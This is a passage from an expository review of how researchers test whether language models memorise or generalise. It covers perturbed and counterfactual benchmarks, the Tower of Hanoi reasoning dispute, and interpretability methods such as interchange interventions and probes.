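Changing the numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, so the researchers used ranges close to the original ones and checked that the models could still calculate reliably within them. Hugh Zhang and colleagues had addressed the same problem by discarding new questions until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

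They also pointed out that a template can produce only variations on one problem. Suppose a model has stored a method for questions about phone calls that become cheaper after ten minutes. It will pass every version of that template, but may fail a new kind of question that a person would find just as easy. Templates are therefore a good way to detect stored answers but a poor way to detect stored methods.

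All these scores are out of date. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8k in June 2024, so we can learn little more about the strongest models from tests this easy.

### Edits that break the old solution

Testers can check whether a model has memorised a method by editing a problem so that the method no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes two edits to each problem it takes from MATH, a widely used collection of competition mathematics. The simple edit leaves the solution method intact, while the hard edit changes the problem fundamentally but keeps the wording similar. A shortcut that works for the original problem still works after the simple edit but fails after the hard one.

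For example, take the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 end in a 3 or a 7?" There are ten of each, so the answer is 20. A simple edit changes the 7 to an 8, and adding ten and ten still works. A hard edit changes "end in" to "contain". The answer is now 36, because 19 numbers contain a 3 and 19 contain a 7, but 37 and 73 contain both. A model that still adds ten and ten has applied the old method to a question it no longer fits.

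However, the new question is also harder. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) says that the hard edits in *MATH-Perturb* make the original method useless and the solution somewhat more complex. A lower score could therefore come from the extra difficulty alone. Testers can look for the cause in the wrong answers. If a model keeps answering 20 in the example, it is probably using the old method, but an answer of 38 suggests that it tried the new problem and counted two numbers twice. Testers can also compare the score with the model's score on unrelated new problems of the same difficulty.

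*GSM-Symbolic* has the same weakness where it adds conditions to a question, such as a second price cut or a discount on a large bill. Accuracy fell with each added condition. The researchers took this as support for their view that the models were matching patterns, but longer problems give any solver more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes four steps correctly 81% of the time and eight steps 66% of the time.

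The best-known experiment in "GSM-Symbolic" adds a remark to maths problems that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the scores of all the models tested, with Phi-3-mini's falling by more than 65%.

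This is a serious fault in a system that people rely on, but it may have nothing to do with memorisation. The researchers also gave the models eight worked examples of the same question, with different numbers and without the irrelevant remark. Several models did no better, even though the examples showed the method. Their difficulty seems to have been in separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Schoolchildren might well subtract the five kiwis too, because textbook problems rarely include a number that isn't needed. Only testing people on the same questions would show how far the fault is peculiar to language models.

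### Small changes to wording and code

Other researchers change only the surface of a problem, expecting a model that has memorised it to fail abruptly and one that has learned a general method to cope. *Learned or Memorized?* does this with eight code models and 19 benchmarks. For tasks described in words, it uses another model to write five paraphrases, ordered from the closest to the most distant. For tasks that start from code, it replaces more and more of the variable names with random ones. It defines a model's sensitivity as the largest fall in performance from one level to the next.

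Most models had a sensitivity below 0.4 on program-writing benchmarks, but StarCoder reached about 0.8 on one of them, APPS. StarCoder's training data included APPS, which supports the method, but it also included another benchmark, CodeContest, on which the study reports no comparable rise. High sensitivity can also have causes other than having seen the problem. The researchers acknowledge that a model may fail on the altered version because it knows too little about the subject. Random variable names would probably slow down good programmers too, since sensible names make it easier to see what a program does.

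Low sensitivity is just as hard to interpret. Many researchers had suspected that models train on two popular benchmarks, Defects4J (bugs in real programs) and CVEFixes (security flaws). Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other collections of bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes. The study takes this as a sign of generalisation, but also suggests that a model that has seen many copies of a program may recognise it after small changes and fail only after larger ones. A model could also have zero sensitivity simply because it calls every program unsafe, whatever the variable names are.

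Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When the new wording described people and things indirectly instead of naming them, the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.

This is weak evidence of memorisation. An indirect description makes a question harder for anyone. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The study's breakdown by subject also gives an average fall of 11.5 points instead of 7. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its own score rose by 8.9 points on the plain paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1 got 29% of the original questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the procedure.

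In another test, Reddy and Karmakar hid a word in each question, asked the models to restore it, and counted success as a sign that the model had seen the question before. They compared the success rate with the rate expected from picking a word at random, which is almost zero. But someone who has never seen a question can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. A fairer comparison would use newly written questions, which the models can't have memorised.

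Both studies appeared in 2026 but tested older models, so they say little about the strongest current ones.

### Problems that nobody has solved

If nobody has solved a problem, no training set can contain its solution. Almost no pair of thirty-digit numbers has ever been added, for example, and a calculator can check the answer. In mathematical research, testers can use open problems, such as the many that Paul Erdős left behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, introduced a set of Erdős problems in September 2026.

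But it is hard to be sure that a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. This literature search was useful, but it did not test whether the model could solve the problems itself.

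The case also shows why testers need to know what a model could consult. A model that can search the web may find a solution it never trained on, and someone who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model found the solution or worked it out. Before crediting a model with a new proof, testers therefore have to search for earlier solutions themselves, including solutions to the same problem under another name, and check the record of what the model looked up.

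Even a new proof may consist largely of familiar parts. A model that combines two published theorems in a way nobody had thought of has not stored the solution, though it may well have stored both theorems. The result can still be called generalisation, because the carrying machine also solves new problems by combining stored sums of single digits. But the solution's novelty depends on how much work remained after the known results, which usually only specialists can judge.

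We learn little from a model's failures on open problems, since the best mathematicians have failed on them too. It is hard to estimate the model's success rate on other problems from its successes, because the problems it solves may be ones that few people had seriously tried. Each problem also stops being a useful test once someone publishes a proof, because later models may train on it.

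## Testing with changed rules and larger problems

A model that passes every test with new numbers may still have learned to solve problems only under one set of rules and up to a certain size. Testers can check this by changing a rule or enlarging the problem. For instance, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. A larger problem such as 127 + 135 has no entry in the full table of two-digit sums.

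The full table and the carrying machine add only in base 10, but converting them to base 9 would take very different amounts of work. The carrying machine would have to carry at nine instead of ten, which changes 36 of the 81 sums of single digits from 0 to 8. The full table would need new answers for 4,536 of the 6,561 sums of one- and two-digit numbers written with those digits. The other 2,025, such as 23 + 45, involve no carry and have the same written answer in both bases. A model with a general procedure that treats the base as a setting should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

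### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues made this comparison for eleven tasks. They tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, so the results are dated. Here are GPT-4's scores in per cent, with a range where the changed rule had several versions.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Rule check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
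| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 | 90–100 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing programs | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 82.5 | 40.5 | None of its own |
| Finding the main subject and verb | Unusual word order | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95–100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contrary to common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
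| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions reassigned | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
| Drawing objects with code | Upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87–99 |
| Fingering guitar chords | Strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
| Recalling a note of a melody | Another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
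| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96 |

These scores come from prompts that told GPT-4 to think step by step, except in the program-writing task. Under the changed rules, GPT-4 did worse on all eleven tasks, and on chess it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. But it did much better than chance on most tasks, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

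The last column shows whether GPT-4 understood the new rule. A model that ignores the words "base 9" will fail whether or not it can add in base 9, so the researchers also set an easier task that depends on the same rule. For addition, they gave the model 200 numbers and asked which number comes after each one. Half of the numbers ended in the highest digit of the base, such as 18 in base 9, which is followed by 20. The other half ended in 0, and a model that ignores the base still gets those right.

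A model that always counts in base 10 would therefore score about 50% on this check. GPT-4 scored 90% in base 9, so it was right on at least 80% of the numbers for which the two bases give different answers. Claude scored 47.5%, about what we would expect if it ignored the rule. Its score of 0.9% on the base 9 sums is therefore poor evidence about whether it could apply a rule it understood.

### Less practice or recitation?

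A drop in accuracy under changed rules doesn't show that a model had been retrieving stored answers. Most adults would probably be slower and less accurate in base 9, even though they add by carrying. They have carried at ten for years and would sometimes still do so out of habit.

Wu and colleagues suggested that people might also do worse under changed rules if they had a time limit, but could adapt if they had enough time to think and revise. They did not test any people. Testing this would require giving people the same sums in both bases, with and without a time limit. If people's accuracy fell from 99% in the familiar base to 80% in the other even without a limit, a similar fall in a model would need no special explanation.

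The changed task may also be harder in itself. Base 11 needs an extra digit symbol, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. A musician who recalls a melody in its usual key and then transposes it must get two steps right instead of one. The researchers acknowledge that they could not always match the difficulty of the original and changed tasks.

But some of their results allow a fairer comparison. Adding in base 8 is about as hard as adding in base 9, yet GPT-4 got 60.2% right in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. When it answered without writing out steps, it got 82.3% and 23.4%. Swapping north and south on a map is no harder than swapping east and west, but GPT-4 scored 71% on the first and 23% on the second. Familiarity may explain both gaps, since programmers often use base 8 but rarely base 9, and some plotting software already flips the vertical axis.

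These pairs show that familiarity made a large difference even where difficulty did not. They don't show what GPT-4 had gained from familiarity, which could have been more stored answers in base 8 or more practice at carrying at eight.

Worked examples give some evidence for the second explanation. With 16 worked sums in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen sums cannot supply the answers to thousands of others, so GPT-4 must already have had most of a usable procedure that the instruction alone had not brought out. The researchers emphasised that its accuracy was still below the 99.9% it reached in base 10 with the same number of examples.

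A model could also pass a changed-rule test by relying on memorised answers. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, it could convert them to 25 and 32 in base 10, look up their sum, 57, in a full table of memorised sums, and convert that back to 63, without carrying at nine. Some of the other tasks have easier workarounds. In the logic task, the researchers made premises false by replacing words, for example "dogs" with "headphones". A model could put "dogs" back and solve the familiar version, which may be why GPT-4 did fairly well.

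### Counting answers that fit the old rule

The wrong answers often say more than the score. Suppose a model has to add 27 and 35 in base 9:

| Answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 63 | None; the answer is right |
| 62 | Added in base 10 |
| 57 | Converted to base 10 and added, but did not convert back |
| 53 | Added in base 9 but forgot the carry |

If most of the errors resemble 62, the model is still using the old rule, whereas if most resemble 53, it is applying the new rule but making mistakes. This analysis has to exclude problems like 23 + 45, which have the same answer under both rules. They make up 31% of the base 9 sums, and a model that added in base 10 would get them all right. Wu and colleagues excluded them, so old-rule answers can be counted in their data, although their accuracy figures don't distinguish between types of wrong answer.

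In the drawing task, for example, GPT-4 had to write code that drew a house upside down, along with a line at the top of the picture to check that it understood the instruction. In some cases it correctly moved the line to the bottom but still drew the house upright, so it had understood the instruction but fell back on the usual way of drawing a house.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) counts old-rule answers in a simpler task, "off-by-one addition". The prompt gives examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asks for 3 + 3. A model that has picked up the pattern answers 7, and one that still adds normally answers 6. The share of answers that followed ordinary addition fell steadily as the prompt included more examples. Some answers were neither 6 nor 7, so not every failure was a return to the old rule. The model has to infer the rule from the examples, and with only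 one or two, it may reasonably guess that they contain mistakes and answer 6.

A model that consistently gives old-rule answers may still not be reciting. The full table and the carrying machine both print 62, so we can't tell from this answer whether the model looked up an old sum or applied the old rule of carrying at ten.

No one seems to have repeated all eleven tasks on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes addition in the same five bases among its tests. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a related experiment on two models trained with reinforcement learning. When the problems contained premises contrary to fact, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The paper attributes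 the drop to recitation, partly because of what the models wrote in their reasoning. Both models are small, and the results may not hold for much larger ones.

### Making the problem larger

A larger problem keeps the same rule but requires the solver to apply it more times. The full table fails on every sum that includes a three-digit number. A carrying machine that handles any number of columns, but makes a mistake in one column out of a hundred, gets 98% of two-digit sums right and 37% of hundred-digit sums. A sudden drop in accuracy just beyond the sizes in the training data therefore suggests that the model has stored answers, while a gradual decline suggests that it follows a procedure with occasional errors.

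Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 longer sums:

| Digits in each number | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| 3 | 87.1% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 14.6% |

They noticed that accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 and attributed this to memorisation, because a stored answer is no harder to recall when the numbers are longer. But an unreliable column method would produce a similar pattern. If GPT-4 got each column right 96% of the time in base 10, it would score 92%, 88% and 85% on two-, three- and four-digit sums. At 65% a column in base 9, it would score 42%, 27% and 18%. The real figures are not far from these. GPT-4's training text is also unlikely to have contained the sums of most of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. However, its score of 98.2% on two-digit sums in base 10 is higher than the column method predicts, and those are the sums a model is most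 likely to have stored.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on larger problems, using four puzzles whose size the researchers could control. In June 2025 it received attention well beyond the field, including in *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two rows of *n* checkers change places across a single gap, which takes (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World,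 the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its written reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with the ordinary model V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

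Three further results suggested that the models were not using a general procedure. The models wrote less reasoning as they approached the puzzle size at which they failed, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Claude nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The researchers suspected that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

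Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that faults in the experiment explained most of the failures. One objection was clearly right. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models lost marks for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to fewer pairs. They pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, and that the puzzle can be solved with three.

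The objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, which are words or parts of words. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit the researchers set for Claude and DeepSeek, while thirteen would need about 82,000. But most models failed before nine disks, and eight need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models often stop early to keep their answers short. One output read, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early can't explain wrong moves near the start of a solution, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

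Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. This program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised its text. Writing it shows that the model can produce the method in some form, but not that it can carry out the method move by move.

### Many small slips

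Neither side's main explanation is needed to account for a sudden fall in accuracy. Suppose a model knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi and gets each move right 99% of the time, without correcting its mistakes. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every move.

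Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this when interpreting their results in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in accuracy. They had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if a model reasoned algorithmically and collapse if it matched patterns. Yet in describing the Tower of Hanoi, they include the calculation above and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. The abrupt drops show that these models still failed on large puzzles, but not that they lacked an algorithm.

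Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed a more detailed account of such slips. They suggest that small errors build up in a language model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. The model gives a wrong token once the total error exceeds a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

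accuracy = 1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>,

where *c* is the length of the task. With a noise rate of 0.001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 10, 67% at length 30 and 10% at length 100. It stays high for a while and then falls quickly, with no change in how the model works.

The formula was tested on eight tasks, including addition and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts and three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1). It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. The good fit shows that a steep fall in accuracy is compatible with a procedure that works the same way at every problem size. It does not prove that attention causes the errors, because other mechanisms could produce similar curves.

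In the Apple study, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. A constant risk of error per move does not fully explain this, because the first mistake should then come at about the same point however many disks there were. Something about the larger puzzle made even Claude's early moves less reliable.

### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They shortened each answer in the Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position reached. The model still struggled from about eight disks on, so output length was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, having trouble from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth without breaking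 any rules.

The results for River Crossing were very different when the researchers used only puzzles that have a solution. The model reliably solved versions with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

This is probably because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Actors never leave their agents, so the rule about rival agents never matters. With 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but they all follow the same routine. A boat for three allows no such routine, because three people cannot travel in pairs, so the model has to search for a safe order. The number of people or moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues may have been too quick to suspect a lack of training examples when Claude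 failed with three pairs, since search could have been the obstacle there too.

A test can separate the two difficulties by supplying the method and checking each step. *LEAD* (2026) does this for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The model has to write both the next move and the position after it, so a checker can tell whether it chose the wrong move or chose the right move but wrote the wrong position. Only the first kind of error suggests that the model is not following the method. In the adding machines, the first kind would be carrying at the wrong number, and the second would be carrying correctly but miscopying a digit.

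### Which system is under test?

Lawsen and the Apple researchers disagreed partly because they tested different systems. The Apple researchers tested models that had to write out every move, while Lawsen tested models that could write a program to generate the moves. The same model can behave differently again if it has to answer immediately.

A language model produces each token with one pass through its network. If it immediately answers "85" to an addition problem, it has to get from the question to the answer within a pass or two. If it first writes "7 plus 8 is 15, carry 1", it can read the carry back from its own text when it reaches the tens column. The written steps then hold part of the intermediate results that the network would otherwise have to keep in its internal states.

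*The First Impression Problem* (2025) shows how much a test result can depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning. It gave DeepSeek-R1 a competition problem about number bases whose answer is 211. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is:" made it skip its usual reasoning, and it consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25. This is a fair test of what the network can do without written steps, but not of R1's mathematical ability, because hardly anyone uses the model this way.

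Writing out steps does not always help. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its score on the altered SET game from 21% to 61%, but lowered its score on base 8 addition from 82.3% to 60.2%. Any claim that GPT-4 can add in base 8 therefore has to specify how it was prompted.

A model that can use a calculator or run a program may only need to translate the question. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, it can write one line of code and copy out the answer, 63. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out such tools to test whether the models could carry out the steps themselves. Someone who just needs correct sums should test the model with the calculator it will have in use. If that system passes, it can add, but the result doesn't show whether the network could have added without help.

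## Testing by changing the network's internal states

A network that answers 27 + 35 with 62 may have carried a 1 or reached the answer another way. A researcher with access to the network's activations can learn more by replacing some of them during the calculation. If the replaced activations held the carry, the answer should change in a particular way. This replacement is an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching.

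### The test on a carry

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe three stages: state a hypothesis, align its variables with parts of the network, and intervene. For the carry, the steps are:

1. Write the algorithm as variables. The carry is 1 if the units digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The front part of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry.
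2. Propose where the network holds the carry, for example in four particular units of its second layer.
3. Run the network on a source input, 21 + 34, and record the state of those four units. No carry occurs in this sum.
4. Run the network on a base input, 27 + 35, but replace the state of the four units with the recorded one. Let the rest of the network continue from there.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives for 27 + 35 when someone sets its carry to 0. The tens digits then make 5 and the units digit is still 2, so the prediction is 52.

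The prediction is a wrong sum, and the right answer would count against the hypothesis. Other outputs are informative too:

| Output | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 52 | The four units hold the carry, and the network uses it |
| 62 | The units have no effect on this sum, or the network has another copy of the carry |
| 55 | The units hold the whole answer to the source problem |
| Anything else | The units hold something else, or the change disrupted the network |

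The test makes sense only for a network that can add. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, reports each model's accuracy on sums of numbers with up to two digits. Llama-3.1 8B got 96% right, but Qwen-2.5 0.5B got only 37%. If a model gets 27 + 35 wrong before its internal states are changed, a wrong answer afterwards is weak evidence about how it handles the carry.

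### Scoring many pairs

One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of base and source inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction:

accuracy = (pairs on which the two outputs agree) / (pairs tested).

This score can look respectable even when the proposed units do nothing. A carry occurs in 45% of the 10,000 sums, so two random sums both have a carry 20.25% of the time and both lack one 30.25% of the time. In these pairs, which make up 50.5% of the total, the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay the same. If the units do nothing, the answer always stays the same, so they score 50.5%.

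Only pairs with different carries can distinguish a part of the network that represents the carry from an idle part. A score of 90% on random pairs may result from success on all the pairs with equal carries and about 80% of the others. In a 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues called pairs on which the algorithm's output should change "impactful" and gave them special attention.

An average also doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose the proposed units hold the carry except when the second number is below 10. If the test fails whenever either sum in a pair has a second number below 10, the score on pairs with different carries is 81%. Scattered errors could produce the same score, but here the hypothesis is exactly right for 9,000 of the 10,000 sums. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a way to find the inputs for which a hypothesis holds, building on an idea from the 2021 study.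 In that study, researchers sampled 1,000 inputs, tested all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of inputs in which every pair passed in both directions.

### The formal condition

The carry test is a special case of a general condition, which Geiger and colleagues use in their 2025 account of implementation:

τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>).

In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the change and running the algorithm under it. The symbols have these meanings:

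| Symbol | Meaning | In the carry test |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | The low-level model | The network |
| *H* | The high-level model | The algorithm, written as variables |
| *i* | An intervention on the network | Enter 27 + 35 and hold the four units in their state from 21 + 34 |
| ω(*i*) | The translation of that intervention | Enter 27 + 35 and set the carry to 0 |
| *L*<sub>*i*</sub>, *H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub> | The two models after the interventions | The altered network and the altered algorithm |
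| Run | The values that all the variables take when a model runs | All the network's activations, or all the algorithm's values |
| τ | The translation from activations to the algorithm's values | The rule for reading off the carry and the answer |

If the network passes this test, both sides give a carry of 0 and an answer of 52. The condition resembles Dehghani's definition of implementation, but uses an intervention in place of a step in time. It must hold for every intervention that ω can translate, including changes to several variables at once. When it does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

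The alignment map specifies which activations count as which values, and it can involve several units. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that determines whether two numbers are equal. One unit holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or 0 if it does not. Another likewise holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first. When the numbers are equal, both units are 0; otherwise, exactly one is positive. The map therefore assigns "same" when the activations are equal and "different" when they are not.

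Interchange tests check less than the full condition because they use only states that some real input produces, and researchers usually compare only the final outputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore defines "interchange abstraction" as a separate, weaker relation.

### Reading a variable out with a probe

Researchers can also look for the carry without altering the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides this field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that alter it. The best-known observational method is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. If a probe can predict whether a new sum has a carry, then the activations contain that information.

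A network's internal states may contain information that the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues (2021) show this with a tiny network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. Its first unit holds *x* + *y*, its second *x* + *y* + *z*, and its third *z*. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe can read *x* + *y* perfectly from the first unit, which seems to confirm that the network adds the first two digits and then the third.

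An interchange intervention shows that the network does not use the first unit as hypothesised. With 1 + 2 + 3 as the base and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source, copying the source's value of 9 into that unit would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis were true, but the output is still 6.

A probe can also compute the variable itself, even when the network doesn't. The full table never computes a carry, but to look up 27 + 35 it has to take in the digits 7 and 5. A probe given those digits can learn which pairs add up to 10 or more, and so predict the carry on every sum. To guard against this, researchers compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels, which it can only learn by memorising them. The comparison shows whether the probe is too powerful, but not whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

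In the main experiment of the 2021 study, researchers trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They then looked for where BERT represents the relation between two matching phrases. Probes found information about this relation in nearly all the places the researchers tried, but interchange interventions found only a few where that information affected the answer.

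*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for the carry. A probe could read carries from a language model's activations. The researchers then tried to make the model continue as if the incoming carry had been different, using 64 pairs of problems in which this should change only one digit of the answer. They counted the intervention as a success only if the model gave the complete predicted answer, which it never did.

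A failed interchange test is evidence against a particular variable in a particular place, so this result does not prove that the model has no carry. The researchers acknowledge that they may have intervened in the wrong place, or that the model may organise the sum without a carry of this kind.

### Turning the axes before the swap

Choosing where to intervene is difficult because a trained network rarely has separate units for each variable. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show how this can cause a correct hypothesis to fail the test.

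Their example is a network that takes two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only when both are 1. It has two hidden units:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*  
*h*<sub>2</sub> = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network outputs "true" if *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The hypothesis is that the first unit holds *p* and the second holds *q*. If the base input is *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and the source input is *p* = *q* = 1, then copying *p* from the source into the base should give "true". But replacing the base's *h*<sub>1</sub> with the source's value of 0.60, while keeping the base's *h*<sub>2</sub> of 0.94, gives a sum of 1.54, so the output is "false".

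The network does represent *p* and *q* separately, though not in separate units. We can treat the two activations as the coordinates of a point. The connections into the hidden units rotate the point (*p*, *q*) by 20 degrees. If we rotate the axes by the same angle, the point's new coordinates are exactly *p* and *q*. If we then replace the first new coordinate with the source's and return to the original axes, *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> = 1.88 and the output is "true", as the hypothesis predicts.

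Distributed alignment search does this in as many dimensions as there are units. If *h*<sub>b</sub> and *h*<sub>s</sub> are the activations on the base and source inputs, the new state is

*h* = *R*<sup>−1</sup>(*P*<sub>0</sub>*Rh*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub>*Rh*<sub>s</sub>).

Here *R* rotates the axes, *P*<sub>1</sub> keeps only the coordinates that the researcher assigns to the variable, *P*<sub>0</sub> keeps the others, and *R*<sup>−1</sup> rotates back. To find *R*, a computer starts with some rotation, performs many interchange interventions, measures how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. The network itself does not change during the search.

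The researcher still has to choose how many coordinates the variable gets, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number along with the rotation. When Mueller and colleagues compared methods of locating variables in language models, distributed alignment search did best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way of finding meaningful directions without specifying a variable in advance, did no better than the network's own units.

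Rotations can find only variables that lie along straight directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantially better results from methods that allow curved maps. But greater freedom in the map makes a match weaker evidence, because with no limit on the map, any network can match any algorithm.

### Same or different, twice over

The 2023 study tried the method on a task from psychology. The network is given two pairs of objects and has to determine whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for AABB, where both pairs match, and for ABCD, where neither does. It is "no" for ABCC, where only one pair matches. Some psychologists had argued that such tasks need symbols and that neural networks would never generalise on them. The network got every problem right, including those with objects that were not in its training data.

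The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables: whether the first pair matches, and whether the second does. A network could also reach the answer without ever representing these relations. Geiger and colleagues therefore tested two other algorithms, one with only the first pair's relation as a variable and one that just kept the identity of the first object. These are the best interchange intervention accuracies in the network's first hidden layer:

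| Proposed variables | Rotated axes | Blocks of units | Units nearest to the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First pair's relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With rotated axes, both relations give a perfect match, while the identity of the first object does no better than chance. These scores come from the same pairs used to find the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. But a rotation of 32 units has only 496 adjustable numbers, and the search had 640,000 examples, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the perfect scores.

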